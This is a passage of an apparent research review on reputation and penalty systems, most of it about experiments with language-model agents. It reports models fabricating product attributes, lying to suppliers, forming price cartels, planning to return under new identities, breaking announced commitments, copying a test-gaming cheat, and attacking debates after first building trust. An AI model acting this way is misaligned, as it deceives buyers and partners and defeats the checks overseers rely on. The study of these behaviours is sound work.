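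A person can gain influence by buying tokens, without having shown good judgement. A holder with a poor voting record can outvote one with a good record by owning more tokens. An attacker can also buy tokens shortly before a vote and sell them later, losing only the slashed part and any fall in the price. An earned reputation, by contrast, takes time and correct claims to build, and it shrinks when its owner is wrong. Tokens do, however, resist Sybil attacks, because dividing them among many accounts adds no votes.

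In August 2025, UMA limited the right to propose answers for Polymarket's questions to an approved list, initially of 37 addresses. The list included users whose earlier proposals had been right more than 95% of the time. The change reduces bad proposals, but token holders still settle disputes, so it does not prevent another result like the one on the minerals deal.

### Conference papers under their authors' names

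Scientists risk their standing when they publish, but usually only the reviewers learn about the papers that a conference rejects. Authors can therefore submit careless papers with little risk to their reputation. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed this for 2027 by making all submissions public under the authors' names. It also limited each author to five submissions and required a video for each paper in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee explains that it adopted these rules because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

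Public submission creates an implicit stake, because colleagues and future employers can see a bad paper even if the conference rejects it. The limit of five caps exposure and would restrict a careful author as much as a careless one.

The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions. This increase doesn't show that exposure failed to deter anyone, because AI made papers easier to produce over the same period and nobody knows how many the conference would have received under the old rules. If it would have received 3,000, the new rules prevented almost half of them, but if it would have received 1,500, they prevented none and may have attracted some, since a public submission also lets authors show that they had a result first.

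STOC introduced the publicity, the limit and the video together, so even if submissions had fallen, it would have been unclear which of the three caused the drop. The number of submissions also doesn't measure their quality. To isolate the effect of publicity, a conference could randomly assign authors to public or confidential submission, keep the other rules the same, and compare how many serious errors reviewers found in each group.

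### Who decides, and who leaves

The platforms differ widely in who makes decisions and in how a contributor can correct a wrong one.

| Platform | Who decides | What can correct a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | The company that received the report | Mediation by the platform |
| Community Notes | Volunteers with different viewpoints | Further ratings |
| Augur | Token holders who stake on an answer | A larger stake on another answer, and finally a split |
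| UMA | Token holders, by vote | Nothing after the final vote |
| STOC 2027 | The programme committee | Readers, who can judge the public paper themselves |

On HackerOne, the company that would pay for a report also decides whether it is valid. If the company rejects a valid report, it avoids paying for it, and the reporter loses points as well as the bounty. Publishing rejected reports, as curl wants to do, lets outsiders notice a company that does this often. Augur's weakness is that an honest person can correct a false answer only by finding enough tokens to outbid its supporters.

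A mistaken penalty may also drive good contributors away. In the model by Laszka and colleagues, this happens when the reward no longer covers the effort of meeting the standard. There is little evidence from real platforms. On Community Notes, people went on writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while the use of AI writers grew, so there was no general exodus. But the total could have stayed steady even if careful writers left and less careful ones replaced them. Node.js cannot easily count the newcomers who found a real flaw, saw that they could not submit it and never joined the chat group. A platform could learn more by reviewing a random sample of its rejections and checking whether the people it had wrongly penalised were still contributing a year later.

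## An experiment with language-model sellers who lose sales for false claims

Researchers can run the same software agent with and without a penalty for false claims, a comparison that a platform like Community Notes can't make with its note writers. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues reported an experiment in which language models wrote product listings for a simulated online market and lost sales when buyers complained. The simulated platform only counts complaints, some of which are unjustified, and never checks the listings against the facts.

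### The market and its hidden facts

Yang and colleagues built the market from real catalogues with 3,350 brands and 793,678 products. Each brand is a merchant run by a language model and competes in the categories where the brand really sells. The main tests ran markets of 30 merchants for five or six rounds, using 30 different selections of merchants. In each round, a merchant receives its rivals' listings, its own star rating and sales, and its notes from earlier rounds, then revises its listing to maximise long-run sales. Merchants are told that sales depend on reputation, but not that false claims damage it.

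The catalogue records facts about each product, such as materials, certifications and options, but the merchant sees only some of them. Suppose the record for a jacket lists nylon, a hood and two pockets, and the merchant sees only the nylon and the hood. It can leave the listing as it is, correctly guess "two pockets", or add "waterproof". Only "waterproof" counts as fabrication, because the record does not support it. The fabrication rate is the share of a merchant's added attributes that the record does not support, so a merchant that adds four attributes and gets one right has a rate of 75%. The researchers calculate this rate after each round, and it does not affect the merchant's reputation.

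This rate measures unsupported claims, which are not always lies. A model may add a feature because most jackets of that kind have it, and a catalogue may omit a feature the jacket does have. Both problems make the absolute numbers less certain, but they affect comparisons between merchants with and without a penalty much less, because both groups are measured the same way.

The four models were Google's Gemma-3-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download, and two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash. Under competition, their fabrication rates were between 63% and 80%, even though the prompt told them to list only attributes that the product had. Merchants whose products had no close rivals invented very little, but fabrication rose sharply when several merchants sold nearly the same thing.

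### Asking for honesty

Yang and colleagues then tried six versions of the honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict rule, an appeal to ethics and a checklist. They combined each with one of two kinds of competitive pressure, either telling the merchant to beat its rivals or warning it that leaving out any attribute a top competitor listed would lose the sale.

| Pressure in the prompt | Fabrication without an honesty instruction | Fabrication with one |
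|---|---|---|
| Beat your rivals | 82–99% | 43–93% |
| Match your rivals | 65–88% | 52–83% |

The ranges cover all four models and, in the last column, all six wordings. Only the wording that warned that false claims would lead to complaints, a lower reputation and a penalty made a substantial difference. When the models were under pressure to beat rivals, the warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but Gemma and Llama still fabricated 81% and 72% of the attributes they added.

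These results probably overstate how often a merchant with an ordinary prompt would ignore a request for honesty. The first kind of pressure described beating competitors as the merchant's "ONLY objective", and the second ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers". A model that ignored the honesty instruction had therefore been given conflicting orders. Real operators may well write prompts like these, but the test doesn't show what happens when an operator asks for sales and honesty without saying which comes first.

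Invented features also persuaded the models when they acted as buyers. Yang and colleagues showed the four models an honest listing and a padded one for the same product. When the padded listing had a single invented feature, Gemma preferred it 80% of the time, the two commercial models at least 95% of the time, and Llama almost always. The models saw only the listings and prices, so they had no seller ratings to make them suspicious and no way to check a claim. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to prefer the product with more listed features, and this preference leaves the honest seller with fewer sales.

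### The CARP penalty

The platform's defence is a rule called CARP, which sets how much reputation a merchant loses after each round:

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Basic strength of the penalty | Set by the designer |
| r | The merchant's current reputation | Between 0 and 1 |
| λ | How much more severe the penalty becomes as reputation rises | 3.6 |
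| D | Share of buyers who complained in this round | Observed |
| τ | Complaint rate that the platform forgives | 0.075 |

The last factor is zero until complaints exceed 7.5% of sales. Yang and colleagues call this range a deadband. They assume that 5% of satisfied buyers complain anyway and set the limit at 1.5 times that rate. A merchant with a complaint rate of 5% therefore loses nothing, whatever its reputation.

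Suppose two merchants each have a complaint rate of 17.5%, which is 0.10 above the limit. For a merchant with a reputation of 0.9, the middle factor is 1 + 3.6 × 0.9 = 4.24, and the penalty is 0.424c. For one with a reputation of 0.2, the factor is 1.72 and the penalty is 0.172c. The more trusted merchant loses about two and a half times as many points, but a smaller share of its reputation. If c were 1, its reputation would fall by 47%, from 0.9 to about 0.48, while the other merchant's would fall by 86%, from 0.2 to about 0.03. Reputation then recovers gradually in rounds without a penalty.

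The penalty is more severe for trusted merchants because the model assumes that buyers who trust a seller are less likely to notice or report that it misled them, so its false claims produce fewer complaints. Suppose some amount of fabrication would put a merchant with no reputation 10 percentage points above the limit. With λ at 3.6, the same amount would put a merchant with a perfect reputation only about 2.2 points above it. A flat penalty would be 0.10c for the first merchant and 0.022c for the second, although both had lied equally. Multiplying the second figure by 4.6 makes the penalties equal. If a trusted merchant and an unknown one have the same complaint rate, the trusted one has probably lied more. A trusted merchant's listings also reach more buyers, so its false claims do more harm.

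TRUST, Huang and colleagues' auditing system, does the reverse, because an auditor's chance of being slashed after an error falls as its reputation rises. That makes sense if a good record suggests that the error was innocent, while CARP's approach makes sense if a good record keeps errors from coming to light. A designer would have to measure which effect is larger, since buyers could also be quicker to complain about a five-star seller because they expect more. CARP would then punish trusted sellers too harshly.

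The deadband protects large sellers better than small ones. A seller with 20 honest sales exceeds the limit when two or more buyers complain. If each satisfied buyer has a 5% chance of complaining, this happens in about 26% of rounds. A seller with 1,000 honest sales would almost never exceed the limit by chance. A platform with many small sellers would have to collect complaints over a longer period or allow a wider margin for sellers with few sales.

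### Effects on buyers and honest sellers

Yang and colleagues compared CARP with no penalty at all and with five other rules. They measured welfare as

−(share of buyers misled by a false claim + loss to honest sellers).

A perfect welfare score is zero, which would require an all-knowing platform that removed every false attribute and never harmed an honest merchant. If 10% of buyers were misled and honest sellers lost 4% of their business, the score would be −0.14.

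CARP had the best welfare of the seven policies with all four models, and it was the only penalty under which honest sellers kept all their sales:

| Rule | How it uses complaints | Sales that honest sellers kept |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Ignores them | 100% |
| CARP | Forgives up to 7.5%, and penalises trusted sellers more | 100% |
| Moving average | Gives recent complaints more weight | 96% |
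| Beta reputation | Counts all good and bad outcomes equally | 96% |
| CUSUM | Adds up excess complaints and acts once the total passes a threshold | 96% |
| Flat penalty | Penalises every complaint at the same rate | 91% |
| CARP without the deadband | Penalises every complaint, and trusted sellers more | 89% |

The last row shows that without the deadband, an honest merchant with a reputation of 0.9 and a 5% complaint rate would lose 0.212c every round, and it would lose more points the better its reputation was. The beta rule is essentially Johnson's simple score, so an established merchant can start to lie and keep most of its reputation for a while. CUSUM, a method for detecting sudden changes, misses the lies a merchant tells before its running total reaches the threshold.

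Honest sellers probably kept all their sales partly because the researchers chose how often satisfied buyers complain and set the platform's limit above that rate. A real platform would have to estimate the rate from complaints about honest and dishonest sellers alike, a problem Yang and colleagues leave for later work. The welfare measure treats one misled buyer in a hundred as equal to a 1% loss for honest sellers. In a market for medical devices, harm to buyers would presumably count for more.

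CARP can protect buyers even if it never changes a merchant's behaviour, because a merchant with a poor rating sells less and its false claims reach fewer people. The welfare comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from this effect, since all the merchants also received a note encouraging them to change their listings after a penalty.

### Merchants that stay just under the limit

A merchant that knows about the deadband can try to lie only as much as the platform forgives. Suppose misled buyers complain 30% of the time and satisfied ones 5% of the time. A merchant that misleads a tenth of its buyers then has a complaint rate of 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%, exactly at the limit, and pays no penalty. In general, the largest share it can mislead for free is

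(τ − satisfied buyers' complaint rate) / (misled buyers' complaint rate − satisfied buyers' complaint rate).

Yang and colleagues calculate that a perfectly rational merchant would mislead 2.3% of buyers at the main settings. The share rises to 8.8% if misled buyers complain only 30% of the time, and to 12.5% if satisfied buyers complain 20% of the time and the platform raises its limit to match.

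The language models were much worse at staying just below the limit. Yang and colleagues told them to do this but didn't tell them where the limit was, and the models overshot, with fabrication rates of 47–77%. Their reputations collapsed, and they misled 24–35% of buyers under CARP. The moving average and the beta rule did about as well as CARP, but under CUSUM the same merchants misled 52–71%. A more skilful merchant would make more money from its lies but would mislead fewer buyers than these models did, because it would have to keep its complaint rate down.

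The protection fails when misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. The eBay records suggest this could happen, since buyers left only about one critical rating for every 15 transactions that at least mildly dissatisfied them. If only one misled buyer in 15 complained, a merchant could mislead every buyer and still have a complaint rate of 6.7%, below the 7.5% limit. The comparison is rough, because a mildly dissatisfied buyer was not necessarily misled. A platform whose satisfied buyers rarely complained could also set a lower limit. Still, making it easier to complain might protect buyers more than any change to the formula.

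### Separating the penalty from the reminder

Yang and colleagues ran the same merchants under four conditions, or arms, to test whether the penalty changed what merchants wrote. Some merchants received SPARC, a short text that a program adds to the prompt after a round in which the merchant's reputation fell. The text says that the merchant's score and sales fell, that whatever it changed in its last listing is hurting it, and that it should reverse that change. It doesn't mention honesty or any particular attribute.

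| Arm | Penalty for complaints | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | None |
| B | None | Neutral note |
| C | CARP | Neutral note |
| D | CARP | SPARC |

The neutral note asks the merchant to review its wording and organisation. It is about as long as SPARC and appears in the same rounds as SPARC did for that merchant in arm D. Arm B therefore tests whether any prompt to reflect would make merchants more honest.

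The neutral note in arm B had almost no effect, changing each model's fabrication rate by no more than 0.04 from arm A. Adding the penalty in arm C also changed almost nothing. The large drop came only in arm D, where the rate fell from its arm B level by 0.57 in Gemma (57 fewer false attributes per 100 added) and 0.62 in Llama, the two models that fabricated most. It fell by 0.17 and 0.34 in the two commercial models.

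The penalty in arm C met the basic deterrence condition, because the merchants wanted long-run sales, false claims reduced their sales, and they could see their ratings fall. But they had to work out which change had caused the fall from a handful of rounds in which their rivals were also changing their listings. They also read repeatedly in the prompt that leaving out an attractive feature would lose them buyers. If an agent doesn't connect a penalty with its own conduct, the penalty can't deter that conduct, however large it is.

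The drops of 0.57 and 0.62 came from a version of SPARC with memory. After a merchant's reputation first falls, the prompt keeps an instruction not to bring back the harmful change. Without memory, merchants stopped inventing attributes while their scores were falling and started again once the scores recovered. With memory, fabrication settled at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. The merchants already had their own notes from earlier rounds, so access to a record was evidently not enough without an instruction not to repeat the harmful change.

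### Self-interest or obedience?

Yang and colleagues interpret the result as self-interested honesty, because merchants stopped lying once it lost them sales. As further evidence, they used a language model to classify the reasons merchants gave for changing their listings. Under the penalty with SPARC, 62–80% of the explanations described self-correction, such as removing a claim because the rating had fallen after the merchant added it. Without the penalty, almost none did. At most 13% cited a rule about honesty. A second model's classifications matched the first's for 93% of a sample of 400 explanations.

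But besides giving merchants a reason to reconsider, SPARC's note identifies what caused the fall and ends with an instruction: "Reverse that specific change this round." A merchant that removes its latest inventions may simply be following this instruction. Its explanation would then repeat the note's account of what went wrong, and the classifier would count that as self-correction. It would miss the merchant's obedience to the note because its category for obedience covered only rules about honesty.

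The four arms can't settle the matter, because none of them combines SPARC with lying that goes unpenalized. SPARC appears only after a merchant's reputation falls, and without a penalty reputation never falls. Yang and colleagues did find that a version of the note that appeared in every round made merchants more honest even when lying carried no penalty. They regard this as compliance and designed the final version to avoid it. The result also shows that such a note can change a merchant's behaviour without a penalty, so it is harder to attribute the change to self-interest when the note and the penalty are combined.

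Another comparison supports their interpretation. Some merchants received a hint in every round explaining that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. Between 27% and 69% of their explanations described self-correction, but they still fabricated about half of the attributes they added, compared with 6–31% with SPARC. Yang and colleagues conclude that merchants have to experience the consequences before they act on them. Alternatively, a direct order to undo a recent change may work better than general information about incentives. A fifth arm could distinguish between these explanations by telling merchants how far their score fell after each penalty, but not why it fell or what to do. If fabrication fell as much as it did with SPARC, the case for self-interest would be much stronger.

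An agent that is honest only because it obeys the note in its prompt will stay honest only while the note is there, and it would also obey the note when the note was wrong. For example, if a burst of unjustified complaints lowered the agent's score just after it had added a true claim, SPARC would instruct it to remove that claim.

A platform usually can't edit the prompts of the agents that sell on it, so the merchant's operator would have to install SPARC. An operator who loses sales to complaints has a good reason to do so. The penalty would then deter false claims through the operator, even if the agent learned nothing from it. An operator who earns more from false claims than the penalty costs would not install SPARC.

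### When the penalty works without a note

A penalty can reduce deception without a reminder of this kind. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both sellers and buyers. A seller earned $4 on a high-quality item advertised honestly and $6 on a low-quality item advertised as high-quality. In one version of the market, buyers' ratings were the only check on sellers. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, an $8 deposit that they lost if a buyer challenged the claim and it proved false. A successful challenge turned the $6 profit into a $2 loss.

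| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of falsely advertised items | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

False advertising fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. Once a buyer challenged a warranted lie, the penalty was certain, and it came in the same round as the sale, so the seller could tell which action had caused the loss. Warrants were voluntary, so a dishonest seller could still offer goods without one, but buyers could take the missing warrant as a warning. The results come from only five runs of each market, varied a lot between runs, and depended on details of the setting. In further tests, Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and added stories of financial trouble meant to tempt them. False sales under ratings alone were then below ten per run, far fewer than without the added pressure.

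The buyers in that market always discovered an item's true quality after buying it. Buyers in the CARP market often did not complain when a seller misled them, which is more realistic, but a formula generated their complaints, and in most of the tests a fixed rule chose their purchases. Real buyers might learn to distrust long lists of features, or stop reading ratings. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues ran a marketplace experiment with 250 people that paired language-model sellers with human buyers, and staked claims limited deceptive selling there too. This supports using stakes with real buyers, though sellers staked a deposit that they lost when a claim proved false, not a reputation score based on complaints.

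### Newer models, new identities and collusion

All four models in the CARP experiment were more than a year old when it was published, and newer ones may connect a penalty with its cause more easily. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in one run of a simulated vending business, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. An agent that notices a missing penalty might respond to a real one without a reminder, but the test did not include one.

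Newer models are not reliably more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes three models that each ran a simulated vending machine for a year, and all three lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous supplier's prices. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This test is stricter than checking claims against a catalogue. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of the three and never lied. Behaviour also changed from one version to the next, so a penalty tuned to one model may not suit its successor.

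The merchants in the CARP experiment could not start again under a new name, but many would probably try if they could. Lei and colleagues asked their own sellers about their plans in the market without warrants. In 63% of the answers, the seller intended to return under a new identity after damaging the old one, and every seller planned to exploit buyers near the end. CARP's milder treatment of merchants with low reputations would make a fresh start more attractive, although a new merchant would reach fewer buyers.

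The merchants did not collude either, though some newer models do when they get the chance. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games in the vending test. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Merchants in a market with CARP could agree to advertise the same invented features so that none lost sales to a rival's longer list, but each would still face complaints from misled buyers.

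They could also attack an honest competitor with false complaints. Suppose a merchant with a reputation of 0.9 has 1,000 real sales and 50 unjustified complaints. About 150 fake purchases, each followed by a complaint, would raise its complaint rate from 5% to around 17%. CARP would then penalise it more than twice as heavily as a merchant with a reputation of 0.2 and the same complaint rate. The attackers would have to pay for 150 products, which would cost much less for phone cases than for laptops.

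## Other experiments on reputation among language-model agents

The merchants in the CARP experiment kept inventing product features while their ratings fell, and most improved only after receiving a note to undo their last change. Other researchers have tested reputation in games with exact payoffs, which make it easier to see whether language models behave better when others know their record. Others assume misbehaviour and test whether a group reaches better answers by giving more weight to agents with good records.

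### Cooperation between strangers

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six language models in four games. In each game, everyone does better if all players cooperate, but a player can gain by defecting, the usual term for cheating in such games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing.
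- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns.
- In the public goods game, three players decide whether to pay into a fund that benefits them all.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. The lower price wins a bonus at the other player's expense, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

The instructions told every model to maximise its own points. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules around the games. In one version, the same partners met repeatedly. In two others, players had a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's last three rounds. In one of these, they also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done before. In another version, players could agree on enforceable payments, such as a fine for defecting. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means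 everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Game | No added rules | Partner's record | Partner's record and earlier partners' records | Same partner throughout | Enforceable payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
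| Average | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.80 |

A visible record helped less than half as much as meeting the same partner again, and it did not help in the traveller's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of losing a good record should have been enough to deter defection. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 1 point. After each round there was an 80% chance of another, and the defection stayed visible for three rounds. If every partner in those rounds had defected in response, the player would have lost 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points on average, almost twice the gain. Tewolde and colleagues prove that self-interested players can sustain full cooperation in such games if the records are long enough and the game is likely enough to continue. But universal defection is also stable, because a player who expects others to ignore a good record has no reason to earn one.

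The models punished bad records, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated more with partners who had no history than with partners who had just cooperated. An agent among such partners would do best with a blank record, which it could get by whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick's "dues" deter whitewashing only because newcomers fare worse than established members, and here newcomers fared better.

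Extra information about earlier partners lowered payoffs in all four games, even though it should have helped players tell an unprovoked defection from a deserved punishment. Language models may handle long histories badly, and people also tend to rely on simple rules when they judge a reputation.

### Why a longer future did not help

To test whether models cooperate more when they expect to play for longer, Tewolde and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with different chances of another round:

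| Chance of another round | Average length | Partner's record | Partner's record and earlier partners' records | Same partner throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.3 rounds | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 5 rounds | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 10 rounds | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

When agents saw only their partner's record, cooperation fell as the expected length of the game grew, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When they also saw the additional records, cooperation was again highest in the shortest games, but it did not fall steadily as games got longer. The evidence is limited because it comes from one type of game, with three repetitions of each setting.

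Even with a 70% chance of another round, a defector punished for three rounds would lose 1.53 points on average, more than the 1 point gained by defecting. Longer games were therefore not needed to make defection unprofitable, which could explain why cooperation did not rise, but not why it fell. Part of the fall may have occurred because models were more willing to cooperate with partners who had no history, and the first round makes up about 30% of play in the shortest games but only 10% in the longest. If models cooperated 70% of the time in the first round and 40% afterwards, the average would drop from 49% to 43%. The observed drop was larger, so cooperation would also have to decline in later rounds, perhaps because each defection provoked others. Comparing the same round across games of different expected length would test this.

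A designer could try to strengthen deterrence by raising continuation value, for example with longer contracts. These results suggest first checking whether customers treat agents with good records better than agents with none. If they do not, a longer future does not make a good record more valuable.

### Freedom to choose partners

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results from a weaker model in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. They put 20 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini into three situations: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which one agent doubles another's money and then either shares it as agreed or keeps more than agreed. After each encounter, an agent assessed its partner and itself in writing, with a score from −1 to 1. It could also gossip about the partner and decide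 whether to stay in contact.

| Version | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Taking part in energy saving | Successful investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These figures are averages over the last five rounds of five runs. Agents with good reputations formed close groups and cut off those who cheated, so an agent with a bad reputation lost its partners. In CoopEval, a player with a bad record still got a new partner every round.

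Gossip made little difference, although agents in this design have no other way to learn about conduct they have not experienced themselves. In the energy-saving programme, about 90% of gossip was positive, so it could rarely have damaged anyone's reputation. Without gossip, each agent relies on its own dealings, which resembles CoopEval's repeated play with the same partner more than its public records. In both studies, then, models respond better to what a partner did to them than to reports of what it did to others.

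Some of the cooperation may have had causes other than fear of losing partners. Ren and colleagues gave some agents a character that put collective welfare first, whereas CoopEval's players were all told to maximise their own points. Writing a self-assessment after each encounter may also have reminded agents to behave well, like the note to the CARP merchants. None of the four versions keeps the assessments while removing the freedom to leave a partner, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

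### Records of broken announcements

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied honesty among 20 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The agents built industry and weapons, could attack their neighbours, and drew on a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. The instructions included a false claim that agents could restore it. Each turn, an agent could announce whom it would attack next, if anyone. In some runs, agents also saw how often each neighbour's past announcements had matched its actions.

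Agents' announcements proved false 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it. An announcement counted as false whenever the agent's later action didn't match it, so these figures include agents that changed their minds. Most false announcements were empty threats or named the wrong target. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4–2% of cases.

Showing the record barely changed the overall share of false announcements, but it made attacks after a promise of peace rarer. Groups also did better when the record was shown. The share of the resource left at the end rose from 40% to 54%, or from 46% to 61% when the instructions allowed lying. The share of runs in which the resource ran out fell from 13% to zero, while the number of attacks hardly changed.

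Reputation can therefore help a group without making its members more honest. An agent that knows a neighbour's threats are usually empty may build fewer weapons in response, and weapons use up the resource in this game. This would explain why the group benefited even though lying did not decrease, but Bhandary and colleagues did not test it.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents plan to break their word. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. After each round, every agent gave the others a trust score from 1 to 5, and when planning the next round, it saw the scores it had given. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

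The share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the game and the model. Where the share was highest, the agent's private plan had already described the deviation in more than 90% of cases, so most of these deviations were not changes of mind. In a game where five diners split the bill equally, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% in every round of that game. They gave one another trust scores of about 1 throughout, so breaking more announcements could hardly lower their scores.

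In another game, everyone loses unless one player volunteers. GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in this game at first and more than a third later, perhaps because it learned that others would volunteer. Shi and colleagues ran no games without trust scores, so the improvement in other games may come from seeing the payoffs rather than from the trust scores.

Broken announcements are also a poor measure of harm. In the dinner game, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, about as many as GPT-5.2 agents did. But the Llama agents announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, so each received an average payoff of 2.99, close to the 3 that each gets when everyone orders cheaply. GPT-5.2 agents promised cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, and got only 2. A system that slashed reputation for every broken announcement would have punished both groups about equally.

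When different models played together, some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as talk without consequences. The first group earned less from the first round on, and the gap remained after ten rounds.

The consequences of a bad record varied, which could explain much of the difference between these studies. Ren's agents lost partners if they cheated. Distrusted agents in the sustainability game kept their neighbours, and those in Shi's games stayed in the group, so others could do little except discount their words or retaliate. In CoopEval, players retaliated against those with bad records but treated those with good records no better than those with blank ones.

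### Seeing another agent get caught

A public penalty could also deter agents that only witness it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 relevant experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program or stop and report the fault.

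In Vaid's experiments, only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. In one experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had been penalised, and copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

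Seeing a penalty therefore had some effect, but agents also learned a method from the cheat that they might not have found alone. The risk of rejection gave them little reason not to cheat, because the system rejected any program that failed the faulty test, including every correct one, so a cheat that was caught fared no worse than honest code. The audit line left out what the penalty was and whether it would apply to others, and the agents had no reputation of their own at stake. The experiments show that another agent's punishment is a weak deterrent under these conditions, but not how agents would respond to a stated penalty of their own.

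One remedy would be to record that an agent cheated and lost reputation, but hide its code from other agents. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops them from spreading. To keep penalties open to challenge, a system could let auditors see the evidence but hide it from agents working on similar tasks.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better than rejection if they came early. When the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheat spread to 30% of agents within four rounds without warnings, and to 12% when honest agents posted them.

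The habit also depended on the agent's memory of the conversation. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Of the fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Restarting an agent that has seen others cheat may therefore reduce cheating more than lowering its score.

Most of these experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, without any penalty to deter it.

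### Giving better records more weight

A group may still use agents' records to decide whose answer to believe, even if penalties deter nobody. The attackers in tests of this follow fixed scripts, so the results show whether a group can withstand bad agents, not whether penalties deter them.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to stop malicious agents with high reputations from outvoting an honest majority in multi-agent debate, where several agents answer a question, may revise their answers after discussion, and then combine them. Suppose ten agents answer a mathematics question and their votes are weighted by reputation. If three malicious agents with weights of 0.9 agree on a wrong answer and seven honest agents with weights of 0.3 give the right one, the wrong answer wins by 2.7 to 2.1. With equal weights, it would lose by three to seven.

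The experiments tested seven attacks. In three, the malicious agents work together on a wrong answer. They all submit one chosen at random, search for the one most likely to change the result, or support the same one with different arguments. In two more, they first build a good record by answering honestly. In one of these, all of them then attack on every later task, and in the other, only some attack at a time. In the last two, an agent changes a single arithmetic operation or a single number in an otherwise honest answer.

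MiniRep estimates the quality of each current answer before counting it, so a good record alone does not guarantee influence. The estimate combines the answer's agreement with the other answers and a small language model's judgement. The system also keeps separate scores for long-term and recent quality, and it reduces an agent's weight for three tasks after detecting a suspicious answer. This helps the system react when an agent with a long honest record suddenly starts to attack. Another detector looks for abrupt changes between rounds of discussion, but the main tests had no such rounds, so they did not test it.

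The system also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, and does not count their agreement as independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues assume that a registry shows which model each agent uses, but an operator might declare a false model to escape the limit.

The tests used ten agents, up to three of them malicious, and 100 tasks of each type. The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, including equal voting and several older reputation systems.

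| Task and measure | Best other method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best other method, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
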